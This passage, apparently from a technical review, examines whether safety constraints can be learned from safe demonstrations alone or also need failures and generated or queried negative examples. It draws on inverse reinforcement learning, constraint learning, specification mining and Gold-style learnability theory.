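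Robotics researchers used failures before they tried to learn safety costs this way. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, designed methods that deliberately avoid repeating the mistakes of people who try to demonstrate a task and fail. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combined failed demonstrations with successful ones. They argued that failures are often available anyway, because people learn by trial and error, and that failing on purpose can be easier than succeeding.

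Their method learns a reward instead of a safety rule. It describes each run by features, such as the robot's speed and its distance from people, and requires the policy to match the average features of the successes. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the quantity that it maximises as

H + Σ wₖzₖ − (λ/2) Σ wₖ².

H is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are. The difference zₖ is the policy's average for feature k minus the failed runs' average, and wₖ is a weight the method chooses. For a given zₖ, the best weight is zₖ/λ, so each feature adds zₖ²/(2λ) to the total. The policy therefore scores better the further its feature averages are from those of the failed runs.

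Suppose a robot keeps 2 metres from people in the successes and 0.5 metres in the failures, and moves at the same speed in both. A policy that matches the successes differs from the failures by 1.5 for distance and 0 for speed. With λ = 1, distance adds 1.125 and speed adds nothing, so a feature that successes and failures share does no harm. The method learns from the successes first because it starts with a large λ, at which the failures have almost no effect, and lowers it gradually.

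The requirement to match the successes limits what the failures can add. If both kinds of run began in the same situations and the match were exact, the successes would already determine how the policy differs from the failures. Failures can matter only where the successes leave the policy some freedom, for instance in situations that no successful run covered. This fits the result that Shiarlis and colleagues report from simulated and real robots. Their method learned faster and generalised better than the success-only method it extends, especially when successes were few.

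### Using the time of a failure

*TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds information about time. It counts a run as a failure if the run doesn't reach its goal, so a failure need not break a safety rule. But some of these failures are as permanent as safety violations. For example, a robot that pushes an object off a table can no longer move it to its target. The paper calls a state from which the goal can't be reached a trap state.

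Their method assumes that a failed run ends in a trap and that later steps are more likely to be trapped than earlier ones. Li and colleagues derive a weight for step t of a run with T steps:

w(t) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ, where f = (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1).

Here f is the assumed chance of falling into a trap at step t, and α controls how sharply it rises. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weights are 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5, 0.97 at step 8 and 1 at step 10. A neural network then learns a reward for each state, with a target of +w(t) in successful runs and −w(t) in failed ones. Early states have little weight in either kind of run, and a state that occurs equally often and equally late in both gets a reward near zero.

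The weights suit a robot that gets stuck and stays stuck until the run ends, but they work badly for many safety violations. If the maintenance script deletes its data at step 2 and then makes eight harmless reads, the delete gets a penalty of 0.02 and the last read gets a penalty of 1. Cutting each run off at the violation would fix this, but the reviewer would then have to say when the violation happened.

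TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and collects failures as the robot practises. Compared with six other methods on eight simulated tasks, it had the highest average return on seven and practically tied for first on the eighth. On a maze with hidden traps, it scored 253. The next best method, which also learns from failures, scored 196, and the best method that doesn't learn from failures scored 160.

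### The same learner with and without failures

Comparisons between different methods can't show how much the failures contributed, because the methods also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues therefore trained their own learner in two mazes on successful and failed runs together, on successes alone, and on failures alone. It learned fastest and reached the highest return with both kinds of run. With either kind alone, its final return was slightly lower but still above that of a standard algorithm with no demonstrations. The gaps were wider in the harder maze.

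Along with Shiarlis and colleagues' comparison, this is direct evidence that failures help a learner that already has successes. However, both comparisons measure how quickly and how well the robot learns its task, not how often it breaks a safety rule. In the mazes, leaving out the failures presumably also left fewer runs to learn from, so part of the benefit may have come simply from having more data.

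Neither Chirra and colleagues nor Low and colleagues report such a comparison, and it would make little sense for their methods. If every label is "safe", RLSF sets every p to 1, and TraCeS fits the data perfectly with a survival factor of 1 at every step, so both would learn to allow everything. Comparing them with learners designed for safe runs would be more useful, but would again mix the effect of the failures with differences in method.

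### Where the failed runs come from

A robot has to break the rule before a reviewer can label the violation. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS aims for eventual safety and can behave dangerously early in training. On eight of their tasks, the robot practised for 10 million steps. Such practice is acceptable in a simulator but not with a real car. They suggest collecting labels in simulation before deployment, or from failures that have already happened in use.

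Both suggestions are reasonable, but each weakens the method. A simulator contains only the hazards someone built into it. A log of past failures comes from an older policy, but TraCeS relies on fresh labels because each new policy makes new kinds of mistakes.

Reusing a learned cost can save some labels. Chirra and colleagues trained a second simulated robot, with a different body, on costs learned from the first, and needed no further feedback. On one task, 0.18% of its steps were unsafe, compared with 0.63% for the same robot trained on the true cost, though it also earned about a quarter less reward. The second robot still learned by trial and error, so it still risked violations during training.

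## A third position: generate or ask for the negative examples

A negative example is a run together with the judgement that it is unacceptable, and nobody has to carry out a run to judge it. The maintenance script's programmer can say that "r d" would be wrong even if the script has always made its backups. Researchers who take the third position agree that a learner needs negative examples to rule out rules that are too loose, but they get those examples from a model, a search or a person's answers instead of from accidents.

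Some algorithms that learn from safe runs alone also generate negative examples, but only to find the tightest rule. A method that uses a source beyond the recorded runs, such as the demonstrator's goal or a reviewer's knowledge, can generate negative examples that add information, although those examples can be wrong.

### Suspicious states in better-scoring runs

In the two-bridge example, an agent that takes the lower bridge earns more reward than the expert, so it has probably broken a rule, but most of its route may still be harmless. Anwar and colleagues' training loop makes the constraint stricter about every step the agent took. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) found that the loop could forbid states that the demonstrator had visited.

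Their own method, PUCL, treats the states in a better-scoring run as unlabelled. It then looks for the ones that are most likely to be forbidden:

1. Train a policy to earn reward while avoiding the states that the current constraint forbids.
2. Run it from the demonstrations' starting points. Keep the runs that score higher than the matching demonstration, with an allowance for imperfect demonstrators.
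3. For each state in these runs, measure the average distance to the nearest one to three demonstrated states. Mark the state as forbidden if the distance exceeds a threshold.
4. In each run, also mark the state closest to those already marked, because the true boundary may lie nearer to the demonstrations than the threshold does.
5. Train a classifier with the demonstrated states as allowed and all the states marked so far as forbidden. Return to step 1.

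In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders. From ten demonstrations, PUCL marked 94% of the forbidden space, and the arm spent less than 0.5% of its steps there. However, only 48% of the space PUCL marked was forbidden. In another test, the arm exceeded a hidden speed limit in 3.5% of its steps with PUCL and 28.1% with Anwar and colleagues' method.

The result depends on the threshold, which Peng and Billard describe as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. If it is zero, almost every state the demonstrator did not visit becomes forbidden. For a robot whose state consists of 18 numbers, they set the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden. That percentage is hard to choose for the same reason as the limit on an automaton's size.

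### Imagined runs from a learned model

PUCL's policy may break the rule while it practises. In Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), their method for learning constraints without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues imagine the better-scoring runs instead of carrying them out:

1. Train a network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the actions. Use the network to predict where the altered actions would lead, and do this 64 times.
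3. Predict the result of the original actions in the same way. Keep an altered sequence if it scores higher, counting both the reward on the way and the estimated future reward from its last state.
4. Train a constraint network ĉ, whose output is positive for forbidden states, to give each kept sequence an average value of at least m.

If the demonstrator found the best allowed run, an altered sequence that scores higher can be called forbidden because at least one of its steps must break a rule. Otherwise, following that sequence and then the best allowed continuation would give an allowed run that beats the best one. This proof assumes perfect predictions and a perfect demonstrator, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect either in practice.

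The training loss adds a term for the imagined sequences to a term for the demonstrations:

L_CF = average over kept sequences of max(m − mean ĉ, 0)²

L_KKT = average over demonstrated steps of ‖∇L̂‖² + 10 max(ĉ, 0)² + 0.01 (λĉ)² + 0.1 |ĉ|

L̂ combines the reward, the constraint and the predicted motion. The first three terms of L_KKT penalise violations of the KKT conditions, such as a constraint that forbids a demonstrated step, and the last term keeps the boundary close to the demonstrations.

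Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with other offline methods, which learn from stored data without further practice. The main one, ICSDICE, received the same 50,000 demonstrated steps plus 200,000 steps from policies that might break the rule. The table shows the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step test episode, and the share of states that were truly forbidden in the imagined sequences and in the 200,000 extra steps.

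| Simulated robot and hidden rule | Imagined states truly forbidden | Extra data truly forbidden | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on forward speed | 85% | 23% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 100% | 37% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 75% | 55% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah, limit on moving back | 87% | 49% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, limit on forward speed | 97% | 74% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

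CF-KKT also did better than ICSDICE in four mazes with hidden obstacles. The overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE.

These are good results for a method that learned its constraint from less data. They don't show that imagined failures are better than labelled ones, because ICSDICE had no labels for which of its extra steps broke the rule. The robots' policies also learned from the extra data after the constraint had filtered it, so only the constraint came from safe runs alone.

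Zhang and colleagues then trained the constraint on each part of the loss separately. When trained on the imagined sequences alone, it ranked allowed and forbidden states better than chance on every task, but it rejected every step they tested it on. It allowed too much on four of the five tasks when trained with the demonstration term alone. The learner could roughly locate the unsafe states from the generated negatives, but it still needed the demonstrations to place the boundary.

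### Counting the learner's own runs as unsafe

PUCL and CF-KKT both need to know the reward. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do without it by assuming that the expert's runs are safe and the learner's own runs are unsafe. They train a barrier function h to be positive on the expert's states and negative on the learner's. The learner is meanwhile rewarded for steps from s to s′ with a high value of

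h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. A step that rapidly lowers h scores badly, especially near the boundary, so the learner slows down as it approaches danger.

A small wheeled robot collided in 10 of 20 trials with one imitation method and in 6 of 20 with another. With the barrier function added, it had no collisions with either method. It then reached its goal in 13 trials with one method but only once with the other, where it probably had fewer chances to collide.

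The labels become less accurate as training succeeds, because a learner that imitates the expert well visits mostly safe states, which the method still labels unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier may suppress safe behaviour that the expert rarely showed. Some of their negative examples were genuine failures, because the robot practised in a simulator with walls and its runs included collisions as well as harmless driving.

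### Guessing which runs the demonstrator rejected

None of these three methods uses the history of a run, so they can't express the backup rule from the script's events alone. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) learns automata, which can express it. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid must avoid lava and reach a recharging tile. Wind pushes the agent into water, and it detours to a drying tile instead of going straight to recharge. The detour makes sense if the agent must dry off before recharging, in which case the direct route is a negative example.

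Their method, DISS, automates this reasoning. It measures the surprise of a demonstration as −log of the probability that an agent with a given task would have produced it. It then alternates between guessing labels and fitting automata to them:

1. Find small DFAs consistent with the labelled examples so far, of which there are none at the start. Pick one at random, favouring the smallest.
2. Calculate how an agent with that task would probably behave, and find a point where the demonstrator's choice was surprising.
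3. Generate a run that leaves the demonstration at that point, and give it the opposite label from the one the DFA gives it. A tempting shortcut that the DFA accepts becomes a negative example.
4. Add the run to the examples and return to step 1. Every ten rounds, go back to one of the example sets that gave the best combination of a small DFA and low surprise.

Step 3 can also produce positive examples. If the demonstrator took a risk that looks foolish given the current task, DISS may relabel the risky outcome as acceptable.

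DISS needed fewer than six rounds to find a likely automaton from one unfinished demonstration and the knowledge that the task involved avoiding lava and recharging. Without that knowledge, it still learned the drying rule from two complete demonstrations. Some details of the automata were wrong because several tasks led to the same behaviour on this grid. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For instance, demonstrations on a map without lava can't show that the agent must avoid it.

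One advantage of DISS over PUCL is that it can drop a wrongly guessed label by returning to an earlier example set. PUCL keeps every state it has marked as forbidden and trains on it again in each later round.

### Searching for runs that refute a rule

A program can also search for examples by running the software. Kang and Lo (2020), in *Adversarial Specification Mining*, start with the traces from a Java class's existing tests and collect every rule of six simple types that no trace contradicts. Their tool, DICE, then tries to write new tests that break these rules. It evolves the tests over many generations, keeping those with a low cost:

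- 0 if the test breaks the rule;
- 0.33 if the test gives an example of the rule being followed;
- 0.66 if the test only contains one of the rule's events;
- 1 if the test contains neither event.

Some rules require one event to come before or after another. A test that follows such a rule often needs only one change to break it. For example, the first tests of a data structure might suggest that it stays empty until "push" is called. If the search replaces "push" with "pushAll", which adds several items at once, the structure becomes non-empty without a call to "push", and the rule is refuted.

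DICE's new runs are positive examples, so they remove rules that are too strict. One of DICE's rule types is ¬a W b, the form of the backup rule. From the script's acceptable runs "b d", "r b d" and "r r", DICE could collect the backup rule and a false rule that no read comes after a backup. If the script can also run "b r d", the search can find that run and discard the false rule. Kang and Lo report that the automata they built from the old and new runs were more accurate than those of earlier miners.

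The method treats anything the software can do as correct use. This is reasonable for documenting a well-tested library, but dangerous for learning a safety rule. If a fault lets the script run "r d", DICE will search for such runs and discard the backup rule when it finds one. Someone would have to judge each new run before it could count against a rule.

### Asking a person about one run at a time

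Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, put the person's judgement at the centre. The person, whom they call the teacher, doesn't have to read formulas or think of counterexamples. The learner chooses the runs, and the teacher says whether each one is acceptable:

1. Ask the teacher to label a few initial runs.
2. List every LTLf formula up to a chosen size that is consistent with the labels. Take one of the smallest as the current hypothesis.
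3. Pick another formula from the list and look for a run on which it disagrees with the hypothesis. If no such run exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, so remove the other one without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the run. Remove every formula that gives the wrong answer. If the hypothesis is among them, the other formula takes its place.
5. Repeat until no formula on the list disagrees with the hypothesis.

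Two questions are enough to choose among the four candidate rules from the first section. All four fit the three acceptable runs: "allow everything", the backup rule, "every delete comes immediately after a backup" and "at most one delete". The programmer is first asked about the run "d", which the first and last rules allow and the other two forbid. The programmer answers that it is unacceptable, which provides a negative example and leaves the middle two rules. The second question is about "b r d", which the backup rule allows and the stricter rule forbids. The programmer answers that it is acceptable, which leaves the backup rule. Neither run has to be executed, so no data is lost.

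Each answer removes at least one candidate, and an ideal question would remove half of those left. Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, running the learner five times on each. A program that knew the right formula acted as the teacher. For 20 formulas, the learner could ask about any sequence of events. For the other 16, it could ask only about runs that were possible in one of four simulated environments, such as an office or a taxi service.

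| | Any sequence | Possible runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels, including the initial runs | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| Correct formula, all rivals compared | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct formula, only three rivals compared per round | 92 of 100 | 40 of 80 |
| Correct formula, all rivals compared after a wrong hint | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

The hints in the last row were answers to questions such as "Do any events happen in the wrong order?" The learner used these answers to narrow the list of candidate formulas. Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%, but a wrong hint could exclude the right formula from the start. Wrong hints did no harm when the learner used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first.

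Sixteen labels is very few for a list that could contain millions of formulas, but the learner was given the size of the right formula to within one symbol, and the largest formulas had only seven symbols. In one trial with the limit raised to nine symbols, the learner generated 31 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory.

A learner can also ask for feedback on runs generated by a learned model. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the learner does this before the agent acts. In the paper's safety test, the reward model recognised all the unsafe states without the agent having visited any. Learners that used only real runs rarely encountered unsafe states in training, and their agents often crashed later. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) extends the approach to complex 3D scenes. People explore while avoiding danger,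 a model trained on their runs generates videos, and people score the videos.

### Whether manufactured negatives can replace real ones

A demonstrator may leave out a better-scoring run because it is forbidden or because they never thought of it. Suppose the maintenance script copies files one at a time because its programmer doesn't know about a faster command. PUCL, CF-KKT and DISS would all tend to treat the faster run as a violation. CF-KKT's focus on small changes helps somewhat, since people are more likely to have noticed a slightly better action than a completely different plan. Existing tests barely examine this problem. The demonstrator in Peng and Billard's reaching tasks was a program trained with full knowledge of the constraint, and the one in Zhang and colleagues' mazes was a route-planning program. Such programs overlook far fewer shortcuts than people do.

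There is better evidence on the effect of an inaccurate reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with an approximation learned by a neural network, CF-KKT's violations rose to roughly two to six times their previous level on all five robot tasks. Training the approximation to match the true reward's slope as well as its value removed much of this increase, but that training requires knowing the true reward.

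The learned model is another source of error. CF-KKT trains its model on safe runs, so its predictions are least reliable where the negative examples should come from. The added noise makes this worse, because in the robot tasks it is so large that more than 60% of the altered actions end up at the limit of what the robot can do, far from most careful driving. The percentages of truly forbidden states in the earlier table don't test the predictions, because Zhang and colleagues applied the true rule to the imagined states, not to the states a real robot would have reached. A wrong prediction can still give the classifier a correctly labelled state. The greater risk is that the model leaves out a hazard, such as a slippery patch that no demonstration crossed, and the learner never generates the run that would have exposed it.

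A person can correct some of these mistakes, but people also make mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic*, a study by Greenman and colleagues, asked people with training in temporal logic whether given runs satisfied given formulas. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) reanalyses the answers and finds that correct ones significantly outnumbered wrong ones, with an exception among the cases where the right answer was "no". That exception matters because recognising violations is the most important part of the person's job here. The study is only indirect evidence, though, since judging a run against one's own intentions may be easier than judging it against a formula.

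Such mistakes are particularly harmful to Roy and Huang's learner, because one wrong label permanently removes the right formula. If a teacher had an independent 5% chance of mislabeling each run, the chance of labeling 16 runs correctly would be 44%. The learner also chooses runs on which plausible rules disagree, and these are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. Roy and Huang leave human teachers and wrong labels to future work.

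Real failures can reveal hazards that the log doesn't capture, which better models and more careful reviewers can't fully do. Suppose the script damages data whenever it deletes while another program is writing to the same folder, and the log doesn't record the other program. No run made of backups, deletes and reads can represent this hazard, so no learner can generate it or ask about it. A real failure would appear in the log as "b d" labelled "unacceptable", next to an identical run labelled "acceptable". No rule can fit both labels, so the engineer can tell that the log is missing something.

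None of these works compares generated negatives with recorded failures in the same learner. The closest evidence is Yang and Sibai's experiment, in which a quadrotor crashed far more often with inferred labels than with true ones. A direct test would train one learner on the same safe runs under four conditions: with no negatives, with recorded failures, with generated runs labelled by the learner, and with generated runs labelled by people. The last three conditions would use equal numbers of negatives. Half of the people providing the demonstrations would not know about a permitted shortcut. The test would need a setting where failures do no harm, such as a disposable copy of a file system, with one hazard that no rewarding path approaches and another that is missing from the learned model.

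The researchers would then count missed violations and false alarms separately on new runs. If generated negatives prevented as many violations as recorded failures did, even for the two awkward hazards, there would be little reason to wait for accidents. If the learned rule forbade the shortcut only when the demonstrators hadn't known about it, the learner would be wrongly inferring a prohibition from their ignorance.

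## Whether safe runs alone can determine the rule

After three acceptable runs of the maintenance script, three wrong rules were tied for tightest. More runs might fix this, so the fairest test of safe runs is whether a learner with an unlimited number of them would eventually settle on the right rule.

### Identification in the limit

Gold gave this question an exact form in 1967, when he asked how a machine could learn a language from example sentences. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, set out his model and the research that followed. It treats a language as a set of strings, so it also covers a set of acceptable runs:

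- The learner has a list of candidate rules, which includes the true one.
- It receives acceptable runs one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions. Every acceptable run turns up eventually, and no unacceptable run ever does. Gold called such a sequence a text.
- After each run, the learner names one candidate.
- It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same candidate and that candidate is correct.

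A learner identifies a family of rules in the limit if it succeeds on every text for every rule in the family. The definition has to cover a whole family because a learner can trivially identify any single rule by always naming it.

Gold's model doesn't limit how much data the learner sees or how often it revises its guess, so a failure to learn in this model is serious. Success means less than it seems to, because in general nobody can tell whether the learner has reached its final answer, and an engineer could have the right rule in a monitor without knowing it was right.

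### A family of safety rules that no learner can identify

Suppose the script retries when the disk is busy, and a safety rule may limit the number of retries. Let a retry, written a, be the only event. Lₙ is the rule "at most n retries", and L∞ sets no limit. For example, L₂ allows the empty run, "a" and "a a". A prefix of a run never has more retries than the run itself, so all these rules are closed under prefixes, which makes them safety rules.

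Any finite set of runs has a longest member. If the longest has seven retries, the set fits L₇ as well as L∞, so no finite log can distinguish "no limit" from a high enough limit. To turn this into a proof that every learner fails, suppose that some learner identifies every Lₙ, and feed it runs as follows:

1. Show it the empty run again and again. This is a text for L₀, so the learner must eventually name L₀.
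2. When it does, show it "a" again and again. The whole sequence is now a text for L₁, so the learner must eventually name L₁.
3. Then show it "a a" until it names L₂, and continue in this way for ever.

The full sequence contains every possible run, so it is a text for L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often on this sequence. Any learner that can identify every finite limit therefore fails when there is no limit.

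Gold proved that no learner can identify from a text any family that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. The languages that DFAs can describe form such a family. The retry rules show that restricting the candidates to safety rules doesn't help, since Lₙ has a DFA with n + 2 states and L∞ has one with a single state. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, cite Gold's explanation that a learner can never tell from a text that its guess is too large.

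The obstacle depends on which rules are in the family, not on any single rule. If the engineer knows that some limit exists, L∞ is excluded, and a learner that always guesses that the limit is the length of the longest safe run so far will eventually identify whichever of the remaining rules is correct.

### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Angluin showed which families a learner can identify. Her condition uses what she called a tell-tale, a finite set of runs that a rule allows but no strictly tighter candidate allows in full. The run with n retries is a tell-tale for Lₙ. L∞ has none, because any finite set of its runs also fits some Lₙ.

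Every rule in an identifiable family must have a tell-tale. If a learner identifies a rule L, there must be a finite sequence of runs from L after which the learner names L and no further runs from L change its guess. Otherwise, someone could build a text that made the learner change its guess forever, as in the proof above. Suppose a strictly tighter candidate also allowed every run in that sequence. If that candidate were the true rule, the learner would keep naming L, since L allows everything the tighter rule allows, and so would fail to identify the true rule. No such candidate can therefore exist, which makes the runs in the sequence a tell-tale for L.

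Tell-tales are also enough if a program can list the members of each one, even if it doesn't indicate when the list is complete. The learner names the first candidate that allows every run seen so far and whose listed tell-tale runs have all appeared. Once a candidate's full tell-tale has appeared, the true rule can't be strictly tighter than that candidate. If the candidate is still wrong, the true rule allows some run that the candidate forbids, and that run will eventually appear and refute it.

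Among safety rules with at most three states, the backup rule has a tell-tale of four runs, "r", "b b d", "b r d" and "b d d", meaning that no tighter rule of that size allows all four. The wrong rule "only deletes may follow a delete" also allows all four, but it isn't tighter than the backup rule because it permits the violation "d". The acceptable run "b d r" refutes this wrong rule.

Every finite family meets Angluin's condition, because a rule's tell-tale needs only one run to exclude each tighter candidate. Limiting the number of states makes the family finite in the search for the tightest automaton. If the true rule is among the candidates, the log will eventually rule out every candidate that forbids an acceptable run. The remaining candidates are at least as loose as the true rule, so the true rule is the only tightest one. Roy and colleagues' search would therefore settle on it,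 given enough data. The wrong answers from three runs came from the short log, not from a flaw in the principle. But this argument depends on the state limit.

Some infinite families are identifiable too. Angluin's simplest test for them is finite thickness, which requires each run to belong to only finitely many candidates. No infinite family of safety rules passes this test, because every safety rule that allows any run also allows the empty run. A less demanding test, finite elasticity, excludes families for which there is an infinite sequence of runs where each new run refutes a candidate that fitted all the earlier ones.

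Rules about waiting pass this test. Let Dₙ be the rule "no delete among the first n events", and let D∞ forbid deletes altogether. If an acceptable run has a delete as its fifth event, only D₀ to D₄ are still possible. The learner can guess D∞ until it sees a delete, then guess the Dₙ with the largest n that fits every run so far. Safe runs can therefore determine a minimum wait even if deletes may be forbidden entirely, but they can't determine a maximum number of retries if there may be no maximum.

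Even when a learner can identify every rule in a family, it may first have to guess rules that are too loose, as in an example from Lange and colleagues. A monitor using such a rule would miss violations. The example relies on the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop, so it may have little bearing on rules for scripts.

### How labels remove the obstacle

Gold also considered a learner that receives every possible run, each with a correct label. If the learner can list the candidate rules, it can identify the true one by always naming the first candidate on the list that is consistent with the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true rule, and each disagrees with it about at least one run. When that run appears, its label eliminates the candidate. Correct labels never eliminate the true rule, so the learner eventually names it and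 never changes its answer.

For example, suppose the list begins L∞, L₀, L₁, L₂ and the true rule is L₂. The learner names L∞ until "a a a" arrives with the label "unacceptable". The acceptable runs "a" and "a a" rule out L₀ and L₁, so the learner then names L₂. Without the failed run, the learner would name L∞ forever. Moving L∞ further down the list would not solve the problem, because its position would still be finite, with infinitely many limits after it.

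This proof assumes that every possible run eventually appears with a correct label, but a failure log contains only the failures that happened and that someone noticed, and some of its labels may be wrong.

Safety rules need fewer labels than the proof assumes, since the label on a bad prefix also covers all its continuations. In the retry family, one failure is enough. If a run with five retries is unacceptable, only L₀ to L₄ remain, and acceptable runs can identify the right one. But if the rule may also limit the number of backups, and every failure in the log involves retries, the learner faces Gold's obstacle again for backups. In general, at least one failure must contradict each looser candidate the learner would otherwise prefer, and a log contains such failures only for hazards that have already caused one.

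### Checking a system against an unknown rule

An engineer may not need to know the whole rule, only whether a particular system breaks it. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) studied a question of this form, whether a detector can tell if a language model hallucinates, or produces fluent but false statements. K is the unknown set of correct statements, which is one of a known list of candidate sets, and G is the set of statements the model can produce. The detector receives the members of K one at a time, and it can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any particular candidate set. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always answers correctly whether G lies entirely inside K.

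Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can detect hallucinations from correct statements alone exactly when a learner can identify the family. Given such a learner, the detector takes its current guess at K at step t and checks the first t statements in a list of all possible statements. If the model can produce one that lies outside the guess, the detector reports a hallucination. Once the guess is right, the check will eventually reach any false statement the model can produce.

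The other direction turns a detector into a learner:

1. At step t, take the first t candidates and discard any that lacks a statement seen so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, run the detector as if the candidate were the model's set of outputs.
3. Name the first candidate in which the detector finds no hallucination.

The examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector eventually rejects every candidate that includes anything outside K. Detection therefore can't be easier than identification.

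The paper illustrates its model with whole numbers. Candidate i consists of all the multiples of i. If K is the even numbers, a model that produces multiples of 4 makes no errors, while one that produces multiples of 3 does. The candidate for i = 1 contains every number, so no example can contradict it. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly conclude that no detector exists for this family. The number i is a tell-tale for candidate i, because any other candidate that contains i also contains all its multiples. A learner can therefore name the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. Given 12, 18 and 8 in turn, it would name 12, 6 and then 2, and no later even number would change its answer. The mistake does not affect the theorem, but the example shows that a candidate can fit every log without preventing the learner from finding the right one.

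With labels, detection becomes possible for every countable family (one whose members fit in a numbered list). The detector receives every possible statement, accurately labeled "correct" or "incorrect". It reports a hallucination if the model can produce any statement labeled "incorrect", and otherwise reports none. This procedure searches through all possible errors without learning K or using the list of candidates.

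Karbasi and colleagues see the contrast as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The contrast supports the general point that negative examples carry information that positive ones lack, but human reviewers label only a tiny share of possible statements. The paper does not establish how many negative examples a detector needs or whether it can still work when some labels are wrong.

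The theorems also apply to safety rules if statements are runs, K is the set of acceptable runs and G is the set of runs a system can produce. For the retry family, no detector can work from acceptable runs alone, because a system that may retry any number of times is acceptable only if there is no limit, and nobody can establish that from a log.

If the system's runs have a maximum length, the impossibility no longer holds. The detector can report a violation until every run the system can produce has appeared among the acceptable ones. This answer is eventually right because the number of possible runs is finite. But a system with three kinds of event and at most 20 steps has more than five billion possible runs, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

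The transfer has two further limits. First, Karbasi and colleagues' detector can check whether the system is able to produce a given run, but when an AI agent's choices are partly random, a thousand trials without that run don't prove that it is impossible. Second, a monitor has to judge a run while it is happening, and a verdict that becomes correct later may come too late to stop the script from deleting data.

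### What missing runs can reveal

Gold's proof uses a sequence of positive examples chosen to mislead the learner, but real logs aren't chosen that way. If the runs are drawn at random, the absence of a run can be evidence against rules that allow it, as in the likelihood calculation for demonstrators with known goals.

Vitányi and Chater cite children's language learning as evidence that people can learn rules from positive examples alone. English speakers say "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". Children learn this with little useful correction, and no inborn principle of grammar could plausibly separate "like" from "enjoy". The difficulty is telling which unheard sentences are wrong, because children have never heard most acceptable sentences either.

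Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, showed how probability can solve this problem. He used stochastic grammars, which assign a probability to each string. His two main assumptions were that the learner has a list of possible grammars with a prior probability for each, and that the examples are independent draws from one grammar on the list. He called the requirement of independent draws from a fixed source "the really strong condition".

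His learner multiplies each grammar's prior probability by the probability that the grammar would generate the examples, then picks the grammar with the highest product. It can stop searching when every remaining grammar has a prior below the best product so far. For almost any choice of priors, enough examples will bring the chance of picking the wrong grammar below any level the user chooses.

One of Horning's examples has ten strings of a's and b's, with 32 letters in total. A grammar that allows every string has four options at each letter. A stricter grammar, which requires an even number of a's, has three. The grammar that allows every string is simpler, so its prior is 256 times as high. But the stricter grammar makes the sample (4/3)³² times as probable, or about 10,000 times. The stricter grammar is therefore roughly 40 times as probable overall, even though the sample contains no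 negative examples.

The calculation works because each grammar specifies how often its strings should occur. Suppose 100 runs of the maintenance script contain at most three retries each. If there were no limit and each attempt had an independent one-in-two chance of needing another retry, a log like this would occur 0.16% of the time. If the chance were one in twenty, it would occur 99.94% of the time. The log is therefore strong evidence of a limit in the first case and almost none in the second. The learner could estimate the chance from the shorter runs, but only by assuming that, without a limit, it would stay the same after the third retry.

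Heinz (2010), in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*, distinguishes two settings that Angluin studied in 1988. In one, the examples come from a fixed but arbitrary distribution, and random sampling doesn't remove Gold's obstacle because long runs can be arbitrarily rare. Karbasi and colleagues likewise note that their impossibility result also holds for random data. In Angluin's other setting, a program can approximate the probabilities, and positive examples are enough for a much wider range of families.

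Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, require a program that can list either all the candidate distributions or all the computable distributions that are not candidates. Their learner then settles on the true distribution with probability 1. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, require only a way to calculate a minimum probability for each string under each candidate language. In the retry example, an engineer would have to know the minimum share of runs that would have four retries if there were no limit.

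These results show that a learner can identify the distribution of the recorded runs, and hence the set of runs that can occur. That set is close to what someone learning a language wants, but it may be much smaller than the set a safety rule should allow. If the script never makes two backups in a row because its programmer saw no need to, even a perfect learner will conclude that doing so is forbidden. The error is at least cautious. If every recorded run is acceptable, the final rule permits no violations, and it raises no false alarms as long as the system and its work stay the same.

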